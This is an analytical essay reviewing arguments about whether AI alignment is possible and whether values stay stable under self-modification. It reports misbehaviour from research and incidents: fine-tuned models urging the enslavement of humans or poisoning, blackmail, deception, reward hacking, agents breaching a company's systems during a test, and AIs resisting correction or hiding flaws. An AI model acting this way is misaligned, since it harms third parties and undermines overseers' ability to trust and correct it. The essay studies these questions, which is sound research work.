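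In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who were then leading OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, wrote that human feedback relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that existing techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes the passage in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*.

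Training could fail here because the model learns a rule that matches people's judgements in every training case but differs from them elsewhere. It could also fail because the judgements are wrong and the model learns to satisfy them.

### Lutz's dilemma

The philosopher Matt Lutz thinks the alignment problem has no solution. In *AI Alignment Is Impossible*, a 2026 essay in the online magazine Persuasion, he writes that AI might not kill everyone because it might be unable to, or because it might care about people too much to do so. AI companies are working hard to make AI more capable, so he asks whether anyone can make it care.

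Lutz gives the example of a sewage pipe in Washington that burst after officials put off repairs, partly to protect an endangered bat. Most people who hear the story think the pipe mattered more than the bats. Lutz isn't worried about a war with machines, but he fears that an AI that wanted to build a solar farm where Phoenix stands would likewise think the farm mattered more than the people there.

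An AI could acquire moral concern by reasoning or by training, and he rejects both:

- **Reasoning:** Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" stands in the way. People cross it by drawing on a sympathy they are born with, and reasoning only shows them how to apply it. An AI would need the sympathy first.
- **Training:** Rewards and punishments cover a finite number of cases, and infinitely many rules fit any finite number of cases. Training therefore can't guarantee what the AI will do next.

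In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) also starts from Hume, and adds the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that human values are many, cannot be reduced to one, and have no common measure. He concludes, more cautiously than Lutz, that giving an AI a fixed statement or model of human values cannot "by itself" produce robust alignment.

Lutz's two options can also work together. He holds that evolution gave people sympathy and reasoning extended it. Training might likewise give an AI some concern for people that its reasoning could then extend. The dilemma therefore depends almost entirely on his argument about training.

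Philosophers call the problem he raises the underdetermination of theory by data. Suppose someone has to work out a rule from the numbers 2, 4, 6. The obvious rule is 2*n*, which makes the next number 8. But this rule fits equally well, whatever the value of *c*:

*f*(*n*) = 2*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

The added term is zero when *n* is 1, 2 or 3, so it doesn't change the numbers already seen. When *n* is 4, it equals 6*c*. If *c* is 1, the next number is 14, and other values of *c* can make it any number. Having more numbers to start with doesn't help, because a longer term can be zero at all their positions.

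If trainers punish an AI for misbehaving in tests, it might learn not to do bad things. But Lutz points out that "don't get caught" and "behave well only while people can punish you" would fit its training just as well. It might even learn an arbitrary rule, such as one that forbids paving over Phoenix but allows paving over Tucson. Children also learn morality from a finite number of scoldings, though the dispositions they already have shape much of what they learn.

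### Arvan's proof

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, had already published a proof along these lines in the journal *AI & Society*. He summarised it in January 2025 in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model can meet an unlimited number of situations, so it could have learned any of infinitely many functions, meaning rules for responding to them.
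2. To know that the model is aligned, researchers need to know how it would behave in situations they haven't tested.
3. All their evidence comes from a tiny part of the possible situations, whether they test the model's behaviour or study its internal workings.
4. Whatever the evidence, some misaligned functions fit it as well as the aligned ones do.
5. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a model is aligned until it misbehaves, which may be too late.

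He compares two functions an AI could follow: always telling humans the truth, and telling them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lying. Until that moment, the two functions give the same answers. The date has passed without any AI taking power, but that rules out only the second function, and a similar one exists for every later date.

If the proof works, it supports the claim that nobody can recognise an aligned AI. It doesn't show that aligned AIs are rare or that an aligned one would later become misaligned.

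Step 3 is the weakest, because it treats a study of the model's workings as another sample of its behaviour. Knowing how something works can settle infinitely many cases at once. Deep Blue's programmers knew, without trying every position, that it would never make an illegal move. A model that was going to start lying on a certain date would need some way of checking the date, and researchers could in principle look for that mechanism. They can't yet read neural networks well enough to be sure it isn't there, but the proof doesn't show that they never will be able to.

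Arvan is more persuasive when he says that the untested situations are ones in which a model has power over humanity. No language model has ever had that power, so no test has shown what one would do with it. This is a specific difference between testing and use, and it might change how a model behaves.

He recommends relying on police, armies and social pressure, as people do with one another. But people's confidence that the police deter crime also rests on a finite number of cases.

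### Which rules learning systems favour

The same problem affects every conclusion people draw from experience. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald anyone had seen was green, but was also "grue", a word he invented for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. People can learn from finite evidence because they consider some of the rules that fit it more likely than others. Whether training can work therefore depends on which rules neural networks tend to learn.

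Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applied the pessimistic reasoning to addition, where anyone can check the answers. Researchers had trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that assign a sum to each pair has about 430 million digits. Keeping only the functions that get all 992 training problems right shortens that number by about 4,000 digits, and almost all the remaining functions get most other problems wrong. By Lutz's reasoning, the network could have learned any of them, but such networks do learn to add.

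Something about ordinary training keeps it from producing networks that do well on the training examples and badly on everything else, even though such networks are possible. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some. These networks were almost perfect in training but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network scored 98.5%, although some of the bad networks were very similar to it internally.

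Counting the possible wrong rules therefore doesn't tell us how likely a network is to learn one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random within the circle. The puzzle has no single answer unless we know how the line is chosen. The post argues that nobody understands how training determines an AI's goals well enough to be confidently optimistic or pessimistic.

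Training corrects a network that has learned the wrong rule for addition, because the network gets sums wrong. But training may not correct an AI with the wrong goals, because the AI might realise that it is in training and behave well so that nobody changes it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that almost any goal would then fit the training data, since good behaviour would be the best way to pursue it. A bias towards simple goals wouldn't lead to the intended one either, because the simplest goals have nothing to do with people.

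Belrose and Pope put the chance that such scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue that it would take long chains of reasoning that are hard for networks to learn, and that networks tend to learn rules whose output doesn't change suddenly when the input changes slightly. Their estimate now looks too confident. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that researchers trying to provoke misbehaviour have since found blackmail, deception and cheating. This suggests that models can do the reasoning that scheming requires, though it doesn't prove that they scheme spontaneously.

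A model can also learn the wrong rule without deceiving anyone. The same comment thread describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept going right. They fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games.

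So a little variety can teach a network the intended rule, even though countless other rules still fit. But the researchers had to know what to vary and be able to vary it. People can train an AI's values only on cases where they can judge the result and correct the AI. They can't include a few cases in which the AI really has escaped their control, and they can't reliably score its work on problems they don't understand. If the AI has learned to do what people approve of instead of what is good for them, its training may never show the difference.

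Belrose and Pope would reply that it is a mistake to look for a precise goal behind an AI's behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies, but would also snap at any other small black dot. They think there is no exact answer to whether the frog is trying to catch flies or dots, and that an AI only needs to behave properly in the situations it is likely to meet. The frog's behaviour is good enough in a pond, where most of the dots are flies. But a highly capable AI would meet and create situations unlike any in its training, and in some of them the behaviour it had learned would be wrong.

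### When a measure becomes a target

Even if an AI learns exactly what its trainers reward, they may be rewarding the wrong thing. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. For example, a hospital that has to reduce waiting times may leave patients outside in ambulances so that their wait officially starts later.

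Suppose that an AI gives medical advice and developers train it on patients' ratings. Let *x* be how reassuring the advice is. Patients like reassurance, so their rating rises with it. Some reassurance also does them good, because frightened people avoid doctors, but too much makes them ignore serious symptoms:

rating = 10*x*

benefit = 10*x* − *x*²

| Reassurance (*x*) | Rating | Benefit to patients |
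|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 30 | 21 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 120 | −24 |

Until *x* reaches 5, everything that improves the rating also helps the patients. Developers who had tested only weak systems, which never got past 5, would conclude that ratings were an excellent guide to how patients were doing. A more capable system would find ways to be more reassuring, and its ratings would keep rising while its patients got worse. The AI would have the same aim throughout but would have become better at achieving it.

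The result depends on the formula. If the benefit were 9*x*, the rating and the benefit would never diverge. They diverge here because reassurance eventually harms the patients in a way that the ratings don't measure. People care about so many things that almost any simple measure leaves some of them out, though the omission may not matter for a long time. Developers could also stop at 5 if they could measure the benefit directly, but they would have only the ratings for work that people can't evaluate. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* goes further and claims that reward hacking is inevitable in any large enough set of possible situations, because covering all the rare ones would take an astronomical amount of computation.

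An AI that pushes a measure too far can do harm without scheming against people. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that generating more plans wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the managers. It would be more likely to choose a plan in which the staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They offer this as a reason not to fear scheming, and it is a fair one, but the patient would still go untreated.

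In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. If METR is right, trying to do well on the test was enough to make the agents break their developers' limits and attack a company that had nothing to do with their task, even without any hostility to people. Agents in a hacking test are not a fair sample of how AI behaves, and some of the agents didn't take part in the attack. But the incident shows that good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't tell us how an AI will treat its limits when they prevent it from getting a high score.

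### Contraception and the sharp left turn

Humans are the usual example of minds that don't want what they were selected for. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. People ended up with desires for sex, food, status and the company of children, which led to many descendants in the conditions of the time, but not with a general wish to spread their genes. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, many of them used it, including evolutionary biologists, who know exactly what selection favours.

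In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work really well in fields far beyond their training and become able to reshape the world as humans can and chimpanzees can't. He thinks their alignment will predictably fail to carry over to those fields. He says there that he is summarising his view rather than arguing for it, but there is a reason to take it seriously. Practical failures correct mistaken beliefs in every field, as when a bridge falls down because its designer was wrong about steel. They don't correct mistaken values in the same way, because an AI that cares about the wrong thing can still build excellent bridges.

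In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the comparison with human evolution is misleading because human abilities grew suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies, and selection changes the next generation's genes only slightly. Humans became far more capable once they could pass on what they had learned through language and culture. AI training already stores what the system learns directly in the network, and new models already learn from the writing of earlier generations. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump.

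Trainers also have more influence over an AI than evolution had over people. They can show a model any situation they can think of and adjust its whole network in response. Natural selection could act only on genes, and it provided no way to show people examples of contraception and discourage its use.

*Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard of evidence would rule out most arguments by analogy, since any two cases work somewhat differently. That is true, but the differences Pope names bear directly on the conclusion. If human abilities rose sharply because culture began to preserve what people learned, and AI already preserves it, then the human case is weak evidence about whether AI's abilities will rise in the same way.

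His objection is weaker against the lesson about contraception. Evolution selected for one thing and produced capable minds that want another, regardless of how fast their abilities grew. But humans are only one example, so they can show that such a mismatch is possible but not how likely it is. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Soares and Yudkowsky, criticizes them for offering an extended metaphor instead of a testable theory.

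*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also describes the opposite view, that "alignment generalizes farther than capabilities". This is plausible in ordinary cases, because it is often easier to know what would be good, such as curing cancer, than to achieve it. The review partly reconciles the two views by pointing to different assumptions about how much freedom AI will have and how closely people will supervise it. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic.

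In October 2023, Pope debated Liron Shapira, who agrees with Yudkowsky and published the debate as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Pope said that human feedback and imitation of human examples had probably solved alignment already, though he allowed that some unknowns could prove him wrong. Shapira answered that an observer a million years ago would have seen fish that were good at swimming and beavers that were good at building dams, and nothing to suggest that a species would go to the moon.

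### What a little bad training does

People can't yet test how values generalise in an AI far more capable than they are, but they can test how values generalise from one subject to another. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a Berkeley nonprofit, ran such a test by accident in early 2025, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes.

Researchers took models that had already had their normal training, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained them a little more on 6,000 requests for computer code. Each request was paired with code that hackers could exploit, and nothing in the examples mentioned that the code was unsafe. When the researchers then asked about other things, one model said that AIs should enslave humans. When told "I've had enough of my husband" and asked what to do, a model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

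The retrained models gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. When asked, the retrained model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. Researchers at Imperial College London later trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports instead of code, and those models gave malicious answers 40% of the time.

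The training examples would have fitted a very narrow rule, such as "write unsafe code when someone asks for code", as well as many bizarre rules of the kind that worry Lutz. But the models often generalised in a way that people can recognise, as if they had learned to play a bad character. The problem is therefore more that trainers may not foresee which sensible-looking rule a network will learn than that it might learn anything at all.

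Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside the models to find out why in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and tested it on 44 questions. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects didn't. Subtle mistakes, which people are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

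Wang and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity before and after this training. Out of 2.1 million features (patterns of activity that a program had picked out), they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful one represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Models trained by rewards also became misaligned, although a reward carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the bad character was already present in some form and took little to bring out.

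They also found that the misalignment caused by training on insecure code was easy to reverse. Another 200 harmless training examples were enough to suppress it completely, even when the examples were unrelated to alignment.

The two results suggest that good behaviour in different situations is linked, so developers may not have to teach it separately for each one. But good behaviour also seems to depend on which character is active, and a small amount of training can change the character. The computer scientist Maarten Buyl told Quanta Magazine that the work supports a growing suspicion that all current alignment methods are "highly superficial". If so, a highly capable AI that learned continually would keep getting training that might switch its character, and its developers could switch it back only if they noticed.

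These experiments have limits, partly because the researchers chose the bad data on purpose. With natural data written by people, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only when the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. When they rewarded models for cheating on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. All the models are also much weaker than today's. In the original experiments, GPT-4o was more affected than two smaller models. One of the researchers, Owain Evans, therefore suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable, but three models from one company are not enough to establish that.

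### Human text and repeated correction

Some researchers think the way developers now build AI has made alignment much easier. According to Transformer, leading AI researchers were debating in 2019 whether an AI could ever learn human values. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played millions of games of Go against itself, which could not have taught it what people care about. Language models instead start from an enormous amount of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, says this gives developers a system that already understands human values "fairly innately".

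When trainers reward kindness, the model already has a concept of kindness close to theirs, so it is less likely to learn a strange substitute. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would learn a completely alien rule. But a model can understand values without holding them, and the experiments with insecure code suggest that human text supplies both good and bad characters, and that later training selects among them.

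Garriga-Alonso also argues that alignment doesn't have to work the first time. "We can fail at it many times and still be OK," he writes, because developers learn from each failure. He thinks no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to take over, because new models need a lot of capital, they improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth. He left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. David Dalrymple, of the British government's research agency ARIA, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

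Repeated correction is the most practical reply to Lutz. An engineer can build an aeroplane without first ruling out infinitely many possible faults, provided she can find the faults that occur and fix them before they kill too many people. The July break-in, which happened after Garriga-Alonso and Leike gave their views, fits their argument in one respect. OpenAI found out what its agents had done and contained them, but only after they had attacked another company.

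Correction works only on flaws that people notice. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, of which people can see 80, and each round of correction removes half of the remaining visible ones. After five rounds, the model has an average of 2.5 visible flaws and all 20 hidden ones. It is much safer than before, but it looks safer than it is because nearly nine-tenths of its remaining flaws are hidden. Correction can also teach a model to hide its flaws, if that is easier than losing them. As the gap between the model's abilities and people's grows, more of its flaws are likely to be hidden.

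Two of the optimists in Transformer, Leike and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, expect evidence from present models to become less useful as models grow more capable, when developers will need it most. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Greenblatt has found that early methods for using AI to help people oversee AI work better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will break down once models are far beyond human ability.

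Repeated correction also requires each new model to be similar enough to the last one for earlier lessons to apply. In the comments on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, one commenter argues that developers can learn from every generation of models without ever taking too large a step. Another replies that this amounts to saying there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet, though he admits he is being uncharitable. The first commenter had already said that he worried most about AI systems improving themselves without people involved. He thought progress might then no longer be gradual, and he wished someone would ban such self-improvement.

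## Self-modification and successor systems

People now test and correct each AI model before they build the next, but an AI that improved itself could skip that step. It might rewrite its own program, retrain its weights, edit its memory, or design a successor to take over its work. These changes all raise much the same problem for long-run alignment, because the resulting system would not be the one that people tested.

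A single change that shifts the AI's aims slightly may do no harm. Over thousands of changes, the outcome depends on whether the shifts add up or something keeps removing them.

### Drift with and without correction

Let *x* be how far an AI's aim lies from its target, on a scale where 0 is perfect alignment and 1 is a serious departure. Each time the AI changes,

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + noise

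The noise is a random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, and *a* is the share of the old error that remains after the change. If *a* is 1, nothing corrects the AI. If *a* is 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the existing error. The table shows the typical size of *x* (its standard deviation) for an AI that starts out perfectly aligned.

| *a* | After 100 changes | After 1,000 changes | After 10,000 changes |
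|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 0.99 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.18 | about 1,500 | about 10⁴² |

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* for a real AI, and nobody knows how to put values on a single scale. But the model shows that even weak correction can work. Removing 1% of the error at each change keeps it near 0.07 indefinitely, whereas if each change amplifies the existing error even slightly, the error soon grows large. Correction also limits the effect of a steady push. If every change moved the aim by 0.01 in the same direction, *x* would reach 100 after 10,000 changes without correction, but would level off at 0.1 if *a* were 0.9.

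The model assumes that whoever does the correcting knows where zero is. An AI that checks each successor against its own current aims has no such fixed reference, so errors accumulate from one successor to the next. In the same way, a carpenter who cuts each plank to match the one before, instead of the first, will end up with planks of the wrong length however carefully he works.

### Trusting a successor by proof

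The most demanding way to keep errors out is to build a successor only after proving that it will act safely. The builder can't check the successor's actions one by one, since it can't foresee all the actions of something more capable than itself. It has to reason in general terms:

1. The successor acts only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor's actions will be safe.

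The obstacle to the second step is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the rules can prove "if these rules prove *P*, then *P* is true", they can also prove *P*. For example, if they could prove that any proof of 1 = 2 would be correct, they could prove that 1 = 2 and would be inconsistent. So a reasoner can't show in general, using its own rules, that whatever those rules prove is true. If the successor reasons by the same rules as its builder, the builder can't take the second step.

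Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. A builder can avoid it by giving the successor weaker rules, because stronger rules can be used to prove that weaker ones are reliable. But each successor then has to give its own successor even weaker rules, so an AI that is supposed to be improving loses mathematical strength with each generation. If an AI started with 50 extra axioms, each implying that the rules below it are reliable, it could approve a successor with 49, and none would be left after 50 generations.

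The obstacle doesn't mean that successors will go wrong. Mathematicians also rely on axioms whose consistency they can't prove from those axioms. Some proof-based agents can also avoid the obstacle. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can first prove that their environment is well behaved in some basic ways. It also shows that one kind of cause-and-effect diagram describes such an environment.

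An agent can also settle for high confidence rather than certainty. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski sketches results of that kind for agents that choose the option with the best expected outcome.

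Unless an AI is certain that a change to itself will preserve its values, the change carries some risk, and these risks add up. If an AI made a billion changes to itself, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining its values, it would have about a 63% chance of ruining them at some point. It could lower the risk by making only changes it knows how to check.

None of this limits developers today, since they don't try to prove that a trained neural network has the right aims. The Löbian obstacle would matter if they did, or if an AI took over development and required such a proof.

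### Which agents keep their goals

An AI that can't prove its successor safe may still want the successor to share its goals, because it judges the successor's future actions by the goals it has now. Gandhi, in the thought experiment, refuses a pill that would make him want to kill for the same reason. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out which agents would act on this reasoning.

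In one thought experiment, an intelligent agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that lets it change its own scoring rule, by typing a command, so that every situation gets full marks. Suppose that it currently wins half its games, that a win scores 1 and anything else 0, and that it counts each later game at 90% of the one before. If it carries on as it is, the expected value of its games is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it types the command, it will have no reason to play well, so suppose it then loses every game.

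| Agent | How it scores future games | How it expects to play after the command | Value it gives the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the rule it will have then | Makes no difference | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present rule | As it does now | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present rule | Badly | 0 |

The hedonistic agent types the command that changes its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between typing it and not, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal unchanged.

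Everitt and colleagues give a general proof that the realistic agent's changes to itself are harmless by its original standard. *Model-based Utility Functions* had earlier concluded that an agent would not choose to change its goal, but it assumed that the agent changes itself only when it expects a definite gain. The newer proof holds however the agent chooses between equally good options.

Goal preservation therefore depends on how an agent evaluates the future, which makes it partly a matter of design. Intelligence alone won't ensure it, since the hedonistic agent could be highly intelligent and still change its goals. But the theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows exactly what each change to itself would do. It also covers only deliberate self-modification, which in this framework excludes ordinary learning, so it doesn't apply to a mind whose values shift as it learns.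 Nor does it rule out the chess agent hacking the board to report wins that never happened.

The realistic agent also has both benefits and risks for its designers, because it will defend a wrong goal as firmly as a right one and may rewrite itself to stop learning new values. In the drift model, it corrects strongly towards its starting point, whatever that is.

### Restoring the original

Wanting to keep a goal doesn't help an AI notice that the goal has already changed, but a stored copy of the original might. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution run by AIs could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

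They first argue that a written constitution may survive for centuries while its readers lose track of what it meant, whereas an institution that had stored a whole AI mind could wake it up and ask. Digital copies are exact, and comparing them reveals damage. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks. The majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of nine about once in eight trillion.

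Keeping the file intact doesn't keep the running AI faithful to it, because the AI has to learn about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if AIs store their values as people seem to, spread across many habits and intuitions, new experiences might shift them. They suggest several remedies:

- The institution restarts an AI in its original state for each novel or important decision, and tells it only what it needs to know.
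- It briefs several restarted copies in different ways and has them discuss the answer, including how to brief one another.
- It regularly resets AIs in routine jobs to a state that it has tested well.
- It has AIs with slightly different backgrounds vote, which removes random drift.
- If all else fails, it keeps its AIs away from questions that might unsettle them, even if philosophy or technology has to stop.

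With these options, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. This keeps small errors from building up across successive versions, since each can be checked against the original.

The claim is about what is feasible, and it depends on two demanding conditions. The institution needs enough military and economic power that nobody else can disrupt it, and somebody must first have aligned the AI properly. Finnveden and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do that, though they suspect people could learn given enough time.

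Restoring a saved copy also works less well for an AI that improves itself than for one that only needs to survive. Suppose an AI has redesigned itself into something much more capable, and its keepers worry that its values have changed. If they restore the original, they lose the improvement. If they keep the new version, the original has to judge a mind more capable than itself, which is the problem people faced in the first place. *AGI and Lock-in* largely avoids this difficulty by assuming AI of roughly human ability. An institution that kept its AIs at that level could use the paper's methods, but one that kept improving them would need other methods as well.

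The argument applies to bad values as well as good ones. *AGI and Lock-in* gives examples that include making future decisions democratically and ensuring reverence for a particular religion. If the Bostonians of 1700 had been able to store a copy of an AI that shared their majority's values, they could have restored that copy whenever the AI began to sympathise with Samuel Sewall. The same method would have protected Sewall's opinions equally well. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk. If people want an AI to follow their values as those values change, it must remain willing to follow them while staying flexible about almost everything else.

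### The case against lasting stability

A singleton is a single agent or authority that controls everything in its reach. The 2023 Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton could last, and disputes the belief that an AI could become one and keep its values.

Eighteenth-century Americans valued liberty and had a fairly clear idea of what it meant. As part of its case, the essay claims that the concept has since become ambiguous, partly because liberty succeeded and changed the society that had defined it. An AI that transformed the world would make its own values ambiguous much faster. De Blanc's agent in the corridor had a small version of this problem, and restarting an earlier copy wouldn't solve it, since that copy's concepts would be even more out of date.

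The essay's other main argument is that a singleton would not stay united. A large system has to divide its work, and the parts develop interests of their own, as happens in armies, intelligence agencies and cities. An outside enemy can hold the parts together, but a singleton has none, so its parts compete with one another for independence. Two data centres running the same AI might end up in an armed dispute. The essay adds that every attempt to design an agent that provably stays united has failed because of Löb's theorem and related results, and concludes that "Value and identity stability are just impossible."

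The lack of a general proof that a system will stay stable does not show that it won't. The historical examples are all people and human institutions, and people can't be restored from a backup as an AI can. An army has interests of its own largely because its soldiers want pay, rank and safety, and AIs doing the army's work need not want those things.

Copies of an AI, however, start to differ as soon as they learn different things, and the remedies in *AGI and Lock-in* limit what the copies can learn. Resets discard their experience, and forbidding some questions prevents discoveries. A dominant institution could perhaps accept these losses because it would have no competitors. The two sides disagree most about whether dominance makes an institution safer or allows it to decay. No institution has ever been that dominant, so there is no historical evidence that could settle the question.

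The essay presents the instability as reassuring, because the evolutionary process that produced human values would continue and no machine could overthrow it. But an AI would not start to care about people just because its values broke down.

### Systems that help correct their own errors

Stored copies hold an AI to a past standard. An alternative is to make people the standard and have the AI keep asking them. In the 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano argued that an AI that roughly shared this aim would get better at it over time.

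Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences. If an AI has a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will pass the distortion on, and later generations may add more. A corrigible AI would rather build successors that share the overseer's preferences than its own. It may be wrong about what the overseer prefers, but it can still know that the overseer would want the errors fixed, so the errors shrink. Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead the walker back.

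In the drift model, this means that *a* is below 1 and that the AI helps to keep it there. Suppose an AI stops wanting correction once *x* passes 1. With *a* at 0.9, that threshold is more than 40 times the typical error, so small errors would almost never carry *x* past it, but a large jump could. Christiano therefore thinks that developers can treat failures as separate events to prevent, without worrying about every slight imperfection.

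The AI's reason for accepting correction matters. Christiano describes an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, so it switches off when she presses the button because she wants it to. If an AI accepted correction only to advance long-term goals it thought they shared, it would start working against her as soon as it noticed a small difference between its goals and hers.

He calls the picture a simplification and grants that some small changes to a mind would make it lose its corrigibility. The experiments with insecure code support this, since a little extra training changed a model's behavior in many unrelated situations. He also admits that corrigibility, like anything else learned in training, can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

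Jeremy Gillen builds his criticism on that last point in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The shipbuilder soon finds and fixes the leaks that appear on the lake. He can't test the effects of storms and rust there, so he has to rely on theory for the rest of the work. If he has plugged each leak without understanding its cause, the ship will do perfectly in his tests but may still sink at sea.

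Gillen gives examples of flaws that would stay hidden until an AI had carried out large research projects, redesigned itself with its engineers' approval and thought hard about why it does what it does. In one example, an AI behaves well by imagining what an overseer would approve of, but it consults this imaginary overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It consults her all the time at first, then less often as it learns more, and eventually it stops, though nobody has changed its goals.

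The AI might want to help find a flaw in its alignment, but before it changes, it and its engineers can only guess what its future self will be like. Afterwards it may no longer want to help. Training it on examples of the bad behaviour may only teach it to pass the test. Gillen expects developers to fix every problem they can see and then run out of evidence, and he thinks this path to highly capable AI is nearly certain to fail.

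In the comments, a reader asks why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the AI is starting to go wrong but still wants to report it. Another points out that people usually lose their religion in stages. The daughter who left her parents' faith probably had doubts for months before she stopped believing, and could have told them. Gillen agrees that religion is a decent analogy and that the AI with the imaginary overseer might change slowly enough to report it. But he thinks most such changes would be quicker, because an AI that examined a habit could see at once that it worked against its goals.

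Gillen has identified a real weakness in Christiano's picture: the correction it relies on works only on errors that somebody can detect. His near-certainty is harder to accept, because it comes from imagining how various AI designs could pass every test and still go wrong, then judging roughly how likely each failure is. He says himself that looking for problems this way could lead him to overestimate the danger. Researchers could also use weaker systems to study how quickly an AI's outlook changes when it examines itself, and the answer may differ between designs.

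Some researchers are trying to build corrigibility into an agent's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes made through approved channels, without making the agent worse at its task. The method aims to remove what an agent would gain by resisting, using the agent's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up. This answers the objection that realistic agents refuse correction. It doesn't ensure that training will produce the intended goal, or that the people using the approved channels will notice what needs changing.

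### Agents that adapt as they work

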